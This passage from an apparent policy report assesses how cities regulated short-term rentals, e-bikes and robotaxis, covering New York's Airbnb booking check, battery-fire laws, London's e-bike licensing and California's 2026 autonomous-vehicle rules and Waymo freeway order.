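The results since 2023 have been disappointing. datastream compared asking rents in neighbourhoods with many and few banned listings, within the same borough and adjusting for new construction, up to May 2026. Its best estimate is that the law saved a typical renter $52 a year, with a range from a $71 loss to a $175 saving. A 2 percent cut, like the one in Los Angeles County, would save $720 a year on a rent of $3,000 a month, so the study rules out an effect that large for the typical renter.

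Part of the reason is that not all of the homes went to tenants. By January 2024, 42 percent of the banned listings had switched to stays of at least 30 nights, as professional hosts in Chicago had done, and 44 percent had left Airbnb. Nobody knows how many of the homes that left Airbnb went to year-round tenants, but even if all of them had, they would have equalled about five months of ordinary homebuilding.

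Because tenants move between neighbourhoods, the method would miss a small effect spread across a whole borough. A saving of $52 a year on each of roughly 2.2 million rented homes would total about $115 million a year, which is worth having if it exists. But no tenant would notice it, and hosts lost about $290 million a year in gross revenue. Some of that loss fell on homeowners in southeast Queens, where many hosts had been letting spare floors near the airport in homes that were never going to be separate apartments.

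Hotels gained more clearly. Clemson University's *Two Ph.D. students published* (2025) summarises research estimating that the law raised the average room rate by $14 to $19 and hotel revenue by $2.1 to $2.9 billion over 18 months. The price estimate is plausible, at 5 to 7 percent of a typical rate, but the revenue estimate looks too high to follow from it. New York has around 130,000 hotel rooms, and an extra $19 a night on every room for 18 months comes to less than $1.4 billion. According to Rental Scale-Up, Charles River Associates' *The Costs of STR Restrictions* (2025), which Airbnb commissioned, put the price rise at 14.4 percent. The city was also housing migrants in thousands of hotel rooms at the time, which pushed prices up regardless of the law.

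The same economists found that the hotel industry had led the campaign for the law and outspent the home-sharing companies on political contributions before it took effect. This is ordinary regulatory capture by an established industry. The hotel industry's campaign doesn't make the booking check a bad design, but it offers a possible reason for the law's strictness that is unrelated to evidence about housing.

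The council has been less willing to revise the law since. A 2024 bill would let owners of one- and two-family homes rent them out while away. Stein, Mironova and colleagues argue against it in *Homes, Not Hotels* (2025), saying it would raise the price of such houses. The bill had made no progress a year later, and in 2026 the council turned down Airbnb's request for a two-month pause during the World Cup. OSE describes the law's purpose as preventing illegal rentals, and by that standard it has succeeded. But supporters had also promised cheaper housing, so the results test has to include that promise.

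### Barcelona and the European Union

Barcelona has gone furthest in restricting short-term rentals. Catalonia began licensing tourist flats before Airbnb became large, and Barcelona stopped issuing new licences in 2014. Still, *Airbnb in tourist cities* (2016) reported that more than half of the Airbnb lodgings there were entire homes, many of them in central residential districts beyond the main hotel areas. In June 2024 the mayor, Jaume Collboni, announced that the city would let all its roughly 10,000 tourist-flat licences lapse in November 2028, relying on a Catalan law that gave existing licences a fixed end date. Spain's Constitutional Court upheld that law in 2025.

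The case for Barcelona's plan to ban licensed tourist flats rests on local evidence. Wachsmuth and St-Hilaire cite a study in which 54 more active listings in a small neighbourhood of the city raised rents there by 1.9 percent. Economists such as Betsey Stevenson are sceptical, and her *Airbnb Bans Don't Make Housing More Affordable* (2024) points to New York. The two cities may well differ, because Barcelona's tourist flats are concentrated in a smaller centre. Nobody can judge the results before 2028, and banning licensed flats creates a new incentive to run unlicensed ones. The plan will depend on the same platform checks as New York's.

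European cities had found those checks hard to impose, partly because EU law protects online intermediaries much as Section 230 does. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1028* (2024), which has applied since May 20, 2026, is meant to give cities a common system. Countries can choose whether to register hosts. In those that do, registration must be online and give each property its own number, and platforms must display the numbers and send the authorities data on guests and nights, according to The Brussels Times' *Online rental platforms face tougher checks as EU data-sharing laws debut*.

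The EU's enforcement duty is lighter than New York's. Platforms must make best efforts to verify registration numbers through random checks, as Rental Scale-Up's *The May 20 EU Data Deadline* explains, so an unregistered flat can still take bookings until it is detected. But even a town with no power to make Airbnb negotiate gets data in a standard format, whereas San Francisco needed a lawsuit and a settlement to get its monthly lists.

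### Scoring the wave

| Test | San Francisco | New York City |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Poor: more than six years from Airbnb's start to the first rule written for it | Poor: an old ban applied, but nothing workable until 2023 |
| Data | Very little until the 2017 settlement, good afterwards | A court blocked the first attempt; good from 2023 |
| Enforcement | Weak until January 2018, strong afterwards | Weak until September 2023, very strong afterwards |
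| Revision | Good: two rewrites in 2016 and a settlement in 2017 | Good up to 2022, little since |
| Results | Fewer commercial rentals | Illegal rentals mostly gone, little or no relief on rents |

San Francisco's changes fit this report's definition of regulatory learning well. The supervisors knew from the register and the analyst's report that hosts were ignoring the law, so they moved the duty to the platforms, which could carry it out. The switch from regulating listings to regulating bookings came from a lawsuit, which on its own would be weaker evidence of learning. But a court can only strike a rule down, and the supervisors still had to find one that would work.

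### Housing and transport officials

New York's taxi regulator already used a booking check, allowing Uber to dispatch only licensed drivers and cars. Local Law 18 applied the same structure to Airbnb more than a decade later. The taxi regulator could suspend Uber's bases when the company withheld records, but Airbnb held no licence that the Office of Special Enforcement (OSE) could suspend. This difference in legal power explains much of the delay.

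It is harder to show that regulators of different technologies learned from one another. OSE draws its team from the city's law, buildings and fire departments, the sheriff and the criminal justice office, but not from the taxi or transport agencies. When OSE received a large number of applications, Klossner turned to the state's housing agency and the buildings department. In its published accounts, the office traces the law to old housing rules and does not mention ride-hail. In San Francisco the Board of Supervisors passed both the Airbnb amendments and the scooter law, so its members may have applied some experience from one to the other, but transport staff cited bikes and mopeds as their precedents. The most direct testimony is a general remark by the Los Angeles transport official who named Airbnb alongside Uber as a source of hard lessons.

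*Who Benefits from the "Sharing" Economy of Airbnb?* (2016) argued that Uber and Airbnb should have different legal frameworks, as taxis and hotels do. Separate rules make sense for zoning or insurance, but the two companies posed the same enforcement problem, because each knew who was trading and the regulator did not. The paper also proposed "transferable sharing rights", tradable permits to rent out a home for a set number of nights. Taxi regulators had long used tradable permits, and by 2016 New York's medallion owners were already losing their savings on them.

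## E-bikes and the limits of borrowed rules

Uber and Airbnb look nothing alike, yet they gave cities the same enforcement problem. By contrast, rental e-bikes, delivery workers' e-bikes and shared scooters look similar, but cities have very different means of controlling each.

The scooter permit suits rental e-bikes well, because a single company owns the fleet and can alter every vehicle at once. Lyft runs New York's bike-share scheme, Citi Bike, and City Hall pressed it to reprogramme the electric bikes to go slower. Their top speed was originally 20 mph, then 18, according to comments quoted by Streetsblog NYC (2025), and it is now 15.

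By the city's estimate, about 65,000 delivery workers in New York ride e-bikes or similar machines. They buy or rent the bikes themselves, so no operator signs a permit, reports positions or pays a fine.

### New York's delivery riders

Until 2020, New York State treated throttle-driven e-bikes as motor vehicles but refused to register them, so nobody could ride them legally. City police fined riders up to $500 and confiscated bikes. In 2017 Mayor Bill de Blasio promised to target the restaurants that depended on e-bike deliveries, but police kept ticketing delivery workers.

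The state legalised e-bikes in April 2020, after the pandemic had made delivery workers essential. The law sorted the bikes into three classes. Class 1 motors help only while the rider pedals, Class 2 bikes have a throttle, and both stop assisting at 20 mph. Class 3 bikes can reach 25 mph on the throttle alone. The state allowed them only in New York City, where they became delivery workers' usual choice (Lebowitz 2026, *City Council Poised To Ban The Fastest E-Bikes*). Legalisation ended an unfair system of fines but put little in its place. E-bikes now had roughly the legal standing of bicycles, although their owners, unlike bicycle owners, need somewhere to charge them overnight.

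### Battery fires and the 2023 law

Many delivery workers charged their bikes at home and kept cheap knock-off batteries as spares. Deaths from lithium-ion battery fires in the city went up and then down:

| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to July 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 0 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 18 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

The figures up to 2022 come from a fire official on a U.S. Fire Administration podcast (2023). Those for 2023 and 2024 come from the annual reports of the city fire department (FDNY), *Local Law 40 of 2023* (2024) and its 2025 successor. The last two come from *FDNY reports NYC's first Li-ion battery fire death of 2026* (Mixson, 2026). The recent counts cover all lithium-ion devices. E-bikes and e-scooters account for roughly 70 percent of the fires, according to IAFF's *Preparation and Response to Lithium-Ion Battery Incidents* (2026).

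In March 2023 the council voted to ban the sale of batteries that shops had reassembled from used ones (Brachfeld, 2023, *Battery outage*). From September 16 that year nobody could sell, lease or rent out an e-bike in the city unless an accredited laboratory had certified its battery and electrical system. The council was treating the e-bike as a dangerous household appliance, which is accurate when the concern is battery safety.

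Deaths then fell by two-thirds in a year, but the law probably explains only part of the drop. A ban on selling unsafe batteries should reduce fires, but the number of fires rose slightly, from 268 in 2023 to 279 in 2024. Fires in buildings fell from 178 to 144, while fires outdoors rose from 90 to 135. The fire department had been telling people to charge outside, and this shift fits that advice better than it fits the sales ban.

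Even the move outdoors explains only some of the drop in deaths. In 2023 there were about ten deaths for every hundred fires in buildings. At that rate, the 144 indoor fires of 2024 would have killed about 15 people, but only six died. People may have escaped sooner, and the department had improved its tactics. 2023 was also probably an unusually bad year. A fire at a Chinatown e-bike shop that June killed at least four people, and with totals this small, one such fire can create an apparent trend.

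The law could also work only slowly, because it did not cover batteries people already owned. The council set up a scheme to exchange them, but a later trade-in programme cost $2 million for 400 bikes, or $5,000 each. The fire department could not enforce the sales ban until Local Law 50 of 2024, which also raised the penalties. That year the department's inspectors made 585 battery-related visits and issued 426 summonses, many for unrelated hazards.

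The single death in 2025 is what we would expect from a slow-acting law, but 2026 fits less well. By late July the city had recorded 235 battery fires, up from 138 at the same point in 2025. Almost all of the increase was outdoors, while fires in buildings rose from 90 to 98. The city therefore still has unsafe batteries, but people seem to be keeping more of them out of their homes. The city has done well on the results test, since its main goal was to prevent deaths. It also did well on revision, because the council required yearly figures and then strengthened the law.

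### A speed limit without speedometers

Collisions were the other complaint about e-bikes, and the city responded with a rule borrowed from cars. In June 2025 Mayor Eric Adams announced a 15 mph speed limit for e-bikes and e-scooters, which took effect that October. The city still let ordinary bicycles go 25 mph, reasoning that they weigh less, according to Gothamist.

A speed limit works adequately for cars because they have speedometers and number plates. The city's comptroller, Brad Lander, told the transport department that e-bike riders cannot tell their exact speed and that an officer may struggle to distinguish a pedal-assisted bike from an ordinary one. He wanted the city to license the delivery industry instead.

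The 15 mph limit outlasted the mayor who imposed it. Zohran Mamdani, who took office in January 2026, ended criminal summonses for cyclists' minor traffic offences in March but kept the limit. In the spring a council member introduced a bill to write it into city law, according to Hoodline's *Council Power Play Slaps 15-MPH Lid On City E-Bikes* (2026), and the limit was still in force in early December. Police recorded 1,023 e-bike collisions in the first eleven months of 2026, up from 867 in the same months of 2025, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *New York tightens rules on high-speed e-bikes*. The increase doesn't prove that the limit failed, because the number of riders may have grown too, but it gives no sign that the limit worked.

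### From riders to shops and apps

In July 2026 a 17-year-old, Gabriel Nacato, died when an SUV hit his e-bike in Lower Manhattan. The bike could go faster than 30 mph, which had been illegal since 2020, and he had no easy way of knowing that. A week later the city sent cease-and-desist letters to more than 40 online retailers, including Amazon and Walmart, threatening fines of up to $2,000 per violation. The transport commissioner, Mike Flynn, called such bikes "motorcycles being marketed to New Yorkers as bicycles", according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Transcript* (2026). He added that there are far fewer retailers than riders to police. The 2023 battery law had followed the same logic, but the city didn't apply it to speed until six years after such fast bikes became illegal.

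On December 3, 2026, the New York City Council passed six e-bike bills. They would end the sale of Class 3 bikes one year after becoming law and ban riding them after about three years, and Mayor Mamdani has 30 days to sign or veto them, according to Bicycle Retailer and Industry News' *NYC Council votes to prohibit electric bikes capable of speeds 25 mph* (2026). The council had some reason for alarm, since e-bike crashes killed 13 people in the first half of 2026, compared with ten a year earlier.

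The new ban mostly affects bikes that were legal. But the transport department found that 45 e-bike riders who died between 2017 and 2025, or 54 percent of the total, were on illegal bikes that go faster than 25 mph, according to 6sqft's *How New York City plans to crack down on illegal e-bikes*. The ban might still help, since a shop could no longer pass off a 35 mph machine as a Class 3 bike, but stopping the sale of illegal bikes would address the deaths more directly. Critics also question whether e-bikes should be the priority. E-bikes accounted for 1.2 percent of the city's traffic injuries and 2.7 percent of its traffic deaths in 2024, according to Streetsblog NYC (2025), a site that campaigns against car dependence. These figures support the critics' point that most of the danger on the streets comes from elsewhere, but they don't measure the risk per trip.

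Delivery workers supported the ban on sales but opposed the ban on riding. Their main group, Los Deliveristas Unidos, asked for five years to adapt and a $100 million fund, and fears that police will go back to stopping riders. The council's trade-in scheme aims to trade in 10,000 bikes for $12.8 million, or $1,280 each, about a quarter of what the earlier programme spent per bike.

Another of the bills requires delivery apps to check that their workers' mopeds comply with the rules (Gonella 2026, *NYC Council poised to pass sweeping e-bike safety measures*). This resembles the check that Airbnb must make before it takes a booking. Workers' groups object that it lets the apps dismiss people who cannot afford a legal vehicle. The objection has merit, because here the worker bears the penalty and the app can find a replacement.

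The delivery apps do have something like a fleet operator's power, because they set delivery times and can penalise slow riders. In March Mamdani proposed that they hand over trip-level data and follow city standards for safe delivery times (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Announces End to Criminal Enforcement for Minor Traffic Offenses*, 2026). A separate bill would require them to hold a city licence. Both proposals treat delivery companies like Uber, which they resemble more than they do scooter companies. The council plans to vote on more e-bike bills in early 2027.

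### London's parked bikes

London has had no permit scheme for its rental e-bikes, though they are the kind of vehicle scooter permits were designed for. Companies run about 50,000 of them under voluntary agreements with individual boroughs, the 32 local authorities that cover London outside the City of London. The border between two boroughs can run down the middle of a road, and a Hammersmith and Fulham councillor complained in Browning (2026), *TfL 'in listening mode' as London awaits e-bike licensing rules*, that riders leave bikes on the side where the rules forbid it.

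London had more control over e-scooters than over the far more numerous e-bikes because British law treats them differently. An e-bike with a small motor that cuts out at 15.5 mph counts as a bicycle, and anyone may rent out bicycles. E-scooters were mostly illegal, and companies could rent them out only inside an official trial, so they had to accept conditions to operate.

At a London Assembly hearing in October 2026, Will Norman, the city's walking and cycling commissioner, called the e-bike system "a mess" and pointed to the scooter trial as a model. Paul Osborn, who speaks for the boroughs on transport, described a "complete lack of any legal basis to enforce" (Browning, 2026, *'It's a mess'*). Boroughs can still refuse to let a company operate. Lime withdrew from Bromley in August after complaints about blocked pavements, and in October Kingston barred Lime's customers from ending trips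 anywhere in the borough.

Parliament has now supplied the missing power through the English Devolution and Community Empowerment Act, which became law in April 2026 and names Transport for London (TfL) as the capital's licensing authority. TfL cannot use the power until the government makes detailed regulations. A consultation on these opened on November 5 and runs to December 31, 2026. It proposes that licences should include parking plans and fleet sizes, and seeks views on data sharing, fees and insurance (Musa, 2026, *England heads towards shared e-bike national standards*).

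The Department for Transport's consultation paper, *Shared cycle scheme licensing* (2026), lists the e-scooter trials and foreign licensing regimes among its sources. Governments rarely say so plainly that experience with one vehicle shaped the rules for another. The proposal sensibly limits its licence and parking rule to schemes whose bikes park in public. An earlier government survey, quoted in RoSPA's *Regulating on Street Micromobility*, had left out companies that lease bikes long-term for use like private ones. This limit means the licence will do nothing about delivery riders.

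Opponents of tighter rules can point out that rental bikes flourished without them. The head of Forest, one of the operators, puts usage at 350,000 trips a day, and the company warns that low fleet caps would make the service less reliable. But Bolt, Voi and Lime all told the government they want consistent rules, so the disagreement is mainly over fleet sizes and parking space. Licensing can be used to penalise bad parking but doesn't add parking spaces, and TfL is paying for around 36,000, fewer than the bikes already on the street.

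| Test | New York, private and delivery e-bikes | London, rental e-bikes |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Poor: an old ban at first, and battery rules only after deaths had begun | Poor: no licensing power in use about eight years after launch |
| Data | Good on fires, weaker on riding | Uneven, and dependent on each borough's agreement |
| Enforcement | Weak against riders, better against shops | Weak: a borough can do little except exclude a company |
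| Revision | Frequent, and best supported by evidence on batteries | Slow, but now drawing on the scooter trials |
| Results | Far fewer fire deaths, more collisions | Heavy use, continuing obstruction |

### How officials classify a new vehicle

The pattern extends beyond e-bikes. In April 2026 the Urbanism Next Center at the University of Oregon and the Shared-Use Mobility Center published a study of more than 80 ordinances, requests for proposals and other policy documents from American cities, covering shared bikes and scooters, ride-hail, robotaxis and microtransit (small vans that pick passengers up near their doors). Urbanism Next's *Shared Mobility Regulations* reports that the less a technology fitted the existing rules, the more the rules differed from place to place.

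Borrowed rules fitted microtransit well. It resembles the booked van services that transit agencies have long run for disabled and elderly people, and its rules generally follow the rules for those services. Scooters and robotaxis had no such close precedent, so agencies improvised.

Several cities trying different rules may find a good one sooner than one city would, so variety is not a failure. The study also found that rules converge as a technology matures and cities copy what others have tested. The variety could also reflect which level of government is responsible, since state rules are more uniform than local ones and cities do most of the regulating for some technologies. And a survey of documents shows what rules cities wrote but not whether they worked.

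According to Vladimir Gallegos, a planner at the Los Angeles transport department, some cities have required delivery robot companies to serve disadvantaged neighbourhoods, as they had with scooter companies, without checking whether the sidewalks there suited robots. "Scooters are not robots," he said in Government Technology's *In Cities, Regulations Often Shape How Mobility Takes Hold*, though he thought they "share a little bit of something". Los Angeles had particular reason for caution because its equity zones had not worked well for scooters.

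Officials facing something new ask what it most resembles and draw on their experience with that. New York has at different times treated e-bikes as unregistered motor vehicles, bicycles, appliances and the tools of delivery companies. Each label came with an existing rule and someone to enforce it against. The appliance label has the best record so far because it addressed the cause of the harm, bad batteries, and applied to sellers, who could prevent it. The motor vehicle label was based on how e-bikes look, and it burdened riders who had little control over what shops sold them.

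Borrowing rules from the most similar earlier technology is a reasonable way to start, and microtransit shows that it can work. It fails when the vehicles are alike but the problem comes from something else, such as who owns the vehicle, where it is parked, or who gains from its speed. Departments with well-practised permit offices are especially prone to this mistake, which is another example of the competency trap. But some apparent mistakes happen because regulators lack the power to act. London councillors knew that rental e-bikes needed to be regulated like scooters, and they spent years asking Parliament for the power to do it.

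## Robotaxis in cities that lack authority over them

American transport officials know what they want to do about robotaxis, but most of them lack the power to do it. London's councillors were in roughly the same position with rental e-bikes. In early 2026 the National Association of City Transportation Officials (NACTO), which represents transport departments in large American and Canadian cities, published a guide for them called *Robotaxis Aren't Coming, They're Here*. The guide bases its call for early preparation on what cities have "learned from previous arrivals of new technologies", giving ride-hail and free-floating bikes and scooters as examples.

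The advice fits that experience. Before the first test car arrives, a city should appoint one official to deal with the companies and bring police, fire and transport staff into one working group. It should ask each company for its service area, number of cars, miles driven with and without passengers, the start and end of each trip, and incident reports.

Much of the guide, however, is for officials who cannot require any of this. In Texas and Florida, state law bars cities from regulating robotaxis. California runs its own permit system, which prevents cities from running theirs. In states such as Washington and Illinois, legislators are still working on a framework and may give cities some authority.

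Where the law doesn't require companies to share data, NACTO expects them to withhold it. It suggests cities count robotaxis from existing video footage, sort through complaints to the city hotline and add a robotaxi checkbox to crash forms. Cities have some leverage through land use, because robotaxis need charging depots and officials can ask for data when they approve a site. Cities collected fees from scooter permits but mostly don't from robotaxis, so the staff who handle robotaxis come from other projects.

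### Two state agencies and no city vote

California had rules for driverless cars before anyone could hail one. The legislature legalised testing with a human driver in 2012, and the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) wrote regulations for it in 2014. In April 2018 the DMV allowed cars with nobody at the wheel. The state's Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which had legalised ride-hailing in 2013, set conditions for free pilot rides in 2018 and for paid ones in 2020. Paid driverless rides in San Francisco began in 2022.

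This is far better timing than for ride-hail, but lessons from ride-hail can't be the original reason. The 2012 law passed in the year that Sidecar and Lyft launched, before the state had learned anything from them. Developers of driverless cars also wanted explicit permission, since an early crash while the law was unclear could have ended the business.

The DMV and the CPUC share the decision. The DMV judges whether a company's cars are safe enough for public roads, and in which areas and conditions, while the CPUC judges how the company will look after its passengers. Neither needs the city's permission. When the CPUC wrote its 2020 rules, it considered giving cities a veto but decided against it to avoid a patchwork of local regulations.

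As a result, some of what worries a city falls outside both reviews. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved an expansion by Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. San Diego's transit agency had protested that stalled cars could block its buses and trolley tracks, and that cities should have a say in whether the service came. The commission's staff replied that road safety was a matter for the DMV and local control a matter for a separate rulemaking. They could consider only whether Waymo's passenger safety plan met the existing rules. The staff applied their procedure correctly, but nobody was required to address the risk of blocked trolley tracks.

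### San Francisco's objections

In January 2023 the San Francisco County Transportation Authority asked the CPUC to reject Waymo's request for commercial service across the city. Its letter described emergency calls about robotaxis that had stopped in traffic lanes, some for several light cycles and others for hours. The reported stops were concentrated downtown and on streets with buses and bike lanes. The authority thought the true number was much higher, because many stops happened late at night, when few people were around to report them.

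The CPUC approved the request on August 10, 2023, allowing Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, to run a paid service at all hours. Within days, Cruise cars had frozen at intersections, blocked emergency crews and collided with a fire engine. According to the California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing, the DMV's only formal powers were to suspend or revoke a permit, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily.

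In September the city's transport and planning agencies, SFMTA, SFCTA and San Francisco Planning (2023), challenged the Waymo decision at the CPUC, which modified its resolution in November but left the approval in place. Five years earlier the SFMTA had itself decided which scooter companies could operate, but on robotaxis its director was filing objections with a state agency.

The city's warning about stopped cars was accurate, but its remedy was to refuse Waymo's expansion entirely. Its evidence was about a nuisance that more limited rules could have addressed.

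### What Cruise withheld

On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in downtown San Francisco and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. The car then tried to pull over with the woman still underneath it, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise executives met DMV officials the next day and showed them video from the car. According to the DMV, the company played the video only up to the first stop, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The officials learned of it from another agency and received the full video about ten days later. Cruise said it had played the whole recording. On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's two driverless permits, for carrying the public and for testing, on the grounds that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented what they did.

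Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate concluded in January 2024 that its staff had meant officials to learn what happened by watching the video, and that a poor internet connection had interrupted it in some meetings. They blamed poor leadership and hostility towards regulators, but found no plan to deceive them. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. It never got its driverless permits back, and General Motors stopped funding the service in late 2024.

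The DMV suspended Cruise's permits 22 days after the crash, whereas the CPUC had fined the ride-hail companies and let them keep operating. Having a permit that the regulator could take away clearly made a difference. But the DMV could judge the crash only from what Cruise and other agencies gave it, and San Francisco, whose streets and emergency crews were involved, had no part in the decision.

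### California's 2026 rules

In January 2024, state senator Dave Cortese introduced SB 915, which would have let local governments regulate autonomous vehicles. San Francisco passed a resolution supporting it, which the Teamsters (2024), a union that represents many professional drivers, welcomed. The bill died in the Assembly that summer. The legislature instead passed AB 1777, a narrower law that left the permits with the state but addressed complaints from San Francisco's police and fire officials.

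In March 2024 the CPUC also let Waymo expand into Los Angeles over the city's objections. Mayor Karen Bass had complained that cities like hers had "little to no input", according to Planetizen's *California Approves Waymo Driverless Taxis* (2024).

Before the new law was fully in force, a power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, knocked out traffic lights. Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. City dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually called Waymo's chief executive. The state had no systematic record of stalled robotaxis, because the DMV heard about them only from social media and news reports.

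The DMV adopted its new regulations on April 28, 2026. It had issued a first draft in August 2024, before the blackout, but several provisions closely match what went wrong during the blackout or in 2023.

| What went wrong | What the 2026 rules provide |
|---|---|
| The DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit | It can also limit fleet size, areas, road types, hours, speed or weather, or require a person in the car |
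| The DMV learned of stalled cars from the news | Companies must report every case in which a person has to rescue a stuck car |
| Emergency staff waited on hold | Companies must answer a dedicated line within 30 seconds |
| Robotaxis got in the way of fire crews | Local emergency officials can close an area, and companies have two minutes to order their cars out |
| Police had no driver to ticket | Officers can issue the company a notice of noncompliance |

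The rules also require companies to test in stages, with 50,000 miles at each stage for an ordinary car, and to make a structured case that their vehicles are safe (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026).

This is strong evidence of learning within a wave. The Assembly paper notes that the DMV's new intermediate powers resemble the fleet cut the DMV had to negotiate with Cruise in 2023. AB 1777 grew out of San Francisco's complaints, so city officials' experience influenced the rules, though it took more than three years and the state decided which parts to accept. The emergency closures give cities their first real power over robotaxis. The police notices are weaker, since the rules attach no penalty to them and don't require companies or the DMV to tell the officer what happened next.

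### The November 2026 freeway order

The DMV soon had reason to use its new powers. Waymo had begun carrying passengers on freeways, and in April and May 2026 its cars drove into construction zones 13 times in Phoenix and San Francisco. The DMV imposed restrictions after incidents on May 18. Waymo recalled thousands of cars in June for a software fix and resumed freeway rides later in the year.

The fix failed on November 5, when three Waymo cars entered a stretch of US Route 101 that was closed for road work near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down, as Potter describes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

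On November 11 the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state, and it announced the order six days later. A spokesman told KQED that the driverless freeway service was "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering zones with workers and equipment in them. He said the attempt to pass the patrol had also contributed (*'Hazard to Public Safety': California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*).

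The DMV added the freeway restriction to Waymo's permits for public service and driverless testing but did not suspend either one, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo's service on ordinary streets continued, and the company said it was still testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel. To have the order lifted, Waymo must show that its cars reliably detect construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

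Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions, and it also paused freeway rides in its other markets, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV* (2026). The absence of injuries is a weak defence when people are working on the road. The regulator responded more precisely than it had with Cruise in 2023, when it had to choose between a voluntary deal and a shutdown. This time it stopped the part of the service that had failed twice and left the rest running.

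### Cities that acted before launch

Cities outside California have tried to settle the rules before paid rides begin. Minneapolis came closest to enacting a strict ordinance. Waymo had been testing cars there with human drivers since the previous winter. The city council then passed rules that would have required a human safety monitor in every autonomous ride-hail car, but Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed them on the grounds that they amounted to a back-door ban. On October 15, 2026, seven council members voted to override him, two short of the nine they needed, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026).

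Supporters said the rules would protect thousands of ride-hail jobs, so the dispute partly continued an older one. The council had passed minimum pay for ride-hail drivers in 2024 over another of Frey's vetoes, before the state replaced the city's rule with its own. Minneapolis had evidently carried over a concern for drivers from ride-hail, but nothing in the robotaxi rules was aimed at blocked fire engines or missing data. Requiring a monitor in every car also removes the saving that makes a robotaxi business possible, so Frey had a point in calling the rules a ban.

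In the same week, St. Paul's council asked its planning commission to study autonomous vehicles and suggest rules on safety, data sharing and worker protection. Starting with a study is slower, but it fits the lessons of scooters better, and the city still has time because Waymo carries no paying passengers in either place.

Boston has been preparing for longer. In 2016 its mayor put the city's transport commissioner in charge of autonomous vehicle tests. The start-up nuTonomy began a real pilot in 2017, with a person at the wheel, in the easy conditions of a waterfront industrial park, and got permission to test in the rest of the city the following year. In 2025, after Waymo sent cars to map the streets, council members proposed an ordinance that would require a study and a human safety operator in each vehicle. Like Minneapolis's, the proposal responds more to worries about jobs than to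 findings from the earlier tests.

New York kept the most control because companies need its permission to operate. The city licenses every for-hire vehicle, and state law does not allow a car to carry the public with nobody at the wheel. In August 2025 the city's transport department gave Waymo its first testing permit, for up to eight cars in Manhattan and Downtown Brooklyn with a trained specialist in the driver's seat. The city extended the permit, which lapsed in March 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing limited commercial service elsewhere in the state, but withdrew the proposal in February. New York avoided a repeat of 2011, when Uber began operating before the arguments over it started. But testing up to eight supervised cars over seven months could teach the city very little about a driverless fleet, so its caution has produced little evidence for the next decision.

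San Diego could only ask the state for control over driverless cars. Its transit board voted 12 to 1 in January 2026 to oppose driverless services without local oversight (Times of San Diego, 2026), then sent the protest that the CPUC set aside in August. In September the city council unanimously passed a nonbinding resolution urging the state to let cities decide "if and how" driverless cars operate (Voice of San Diego, *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo*, 2026). Local transport officials repeated the demand after the freeway order and an incident at a trolley station (Murga, *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*, 2026). Ten months earlier, the transit agency had named trolleys as its first concern.

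### The case against a local veto

The evidence on crashes is the best reason not to give cities the authority over robotaxis that San Diego wants. Crashes involving human drivers kill about 40,000 people a year on American roads, and published comparisons suggest that Waymo's cars injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do. If that is right, more people will be injured in a city that keeps them out.

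Waymo's own researchers produced the main series of studies. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues published the first large one in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2024. They counted the crashes in 7.1 million miles that Waymo cars drove with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. They compared these with crash rates for human drivers in the same areas, based on police crash records and traffic counts. The comparison left out freeways, where Waymo then carried no passengers, and adjusted for injuries not reported to the police. Waymo's cars were in 0.6 injury crashes per million miles, about 80 percent fewer than the 2.8 for human drivers.

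A 2025 follow-up covered 56.7 million miles, added Austin and separated crashes by type. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96 percent less frequent than with human drivers, with a confidence interval of 87 to 99 percent. Injuries to pedestrians and cyclists were also much less frequent, and no type of crash was significantly more common. Waymo has since updated the figures on its website, so news reports from different dates (10News, Potter) give different reductions, ranging from 91 to 95 percent for serious-injury crashes and from 80 to 82 percent for injury crashes.

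A study with the insurer Swiss Re used liability claims instead of police reports. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to nine property damage claims and two injury claims, while the insurer would expect 78 and 26 from human drivers over the same distance. Unlike crash counts, claims partly reflect who was at fault. The gap was almost as large when the researchers compared Waymo only with people driving recent models, so old cars without automatic braking do not fully explain it.

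A rough calculation shows what this is worth to a state. The Assembly paper reports that Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California from 2023 to September 2025, of which 32.3 million were with passengers. At the rates in the 2024 study:

- human drivers covering all 61.5 million miles: 61.5 × 2.8 ≈ 172 injury crashes
- Waymo covering them: 61.5 × 0.6 ≈ 37 injury crashes

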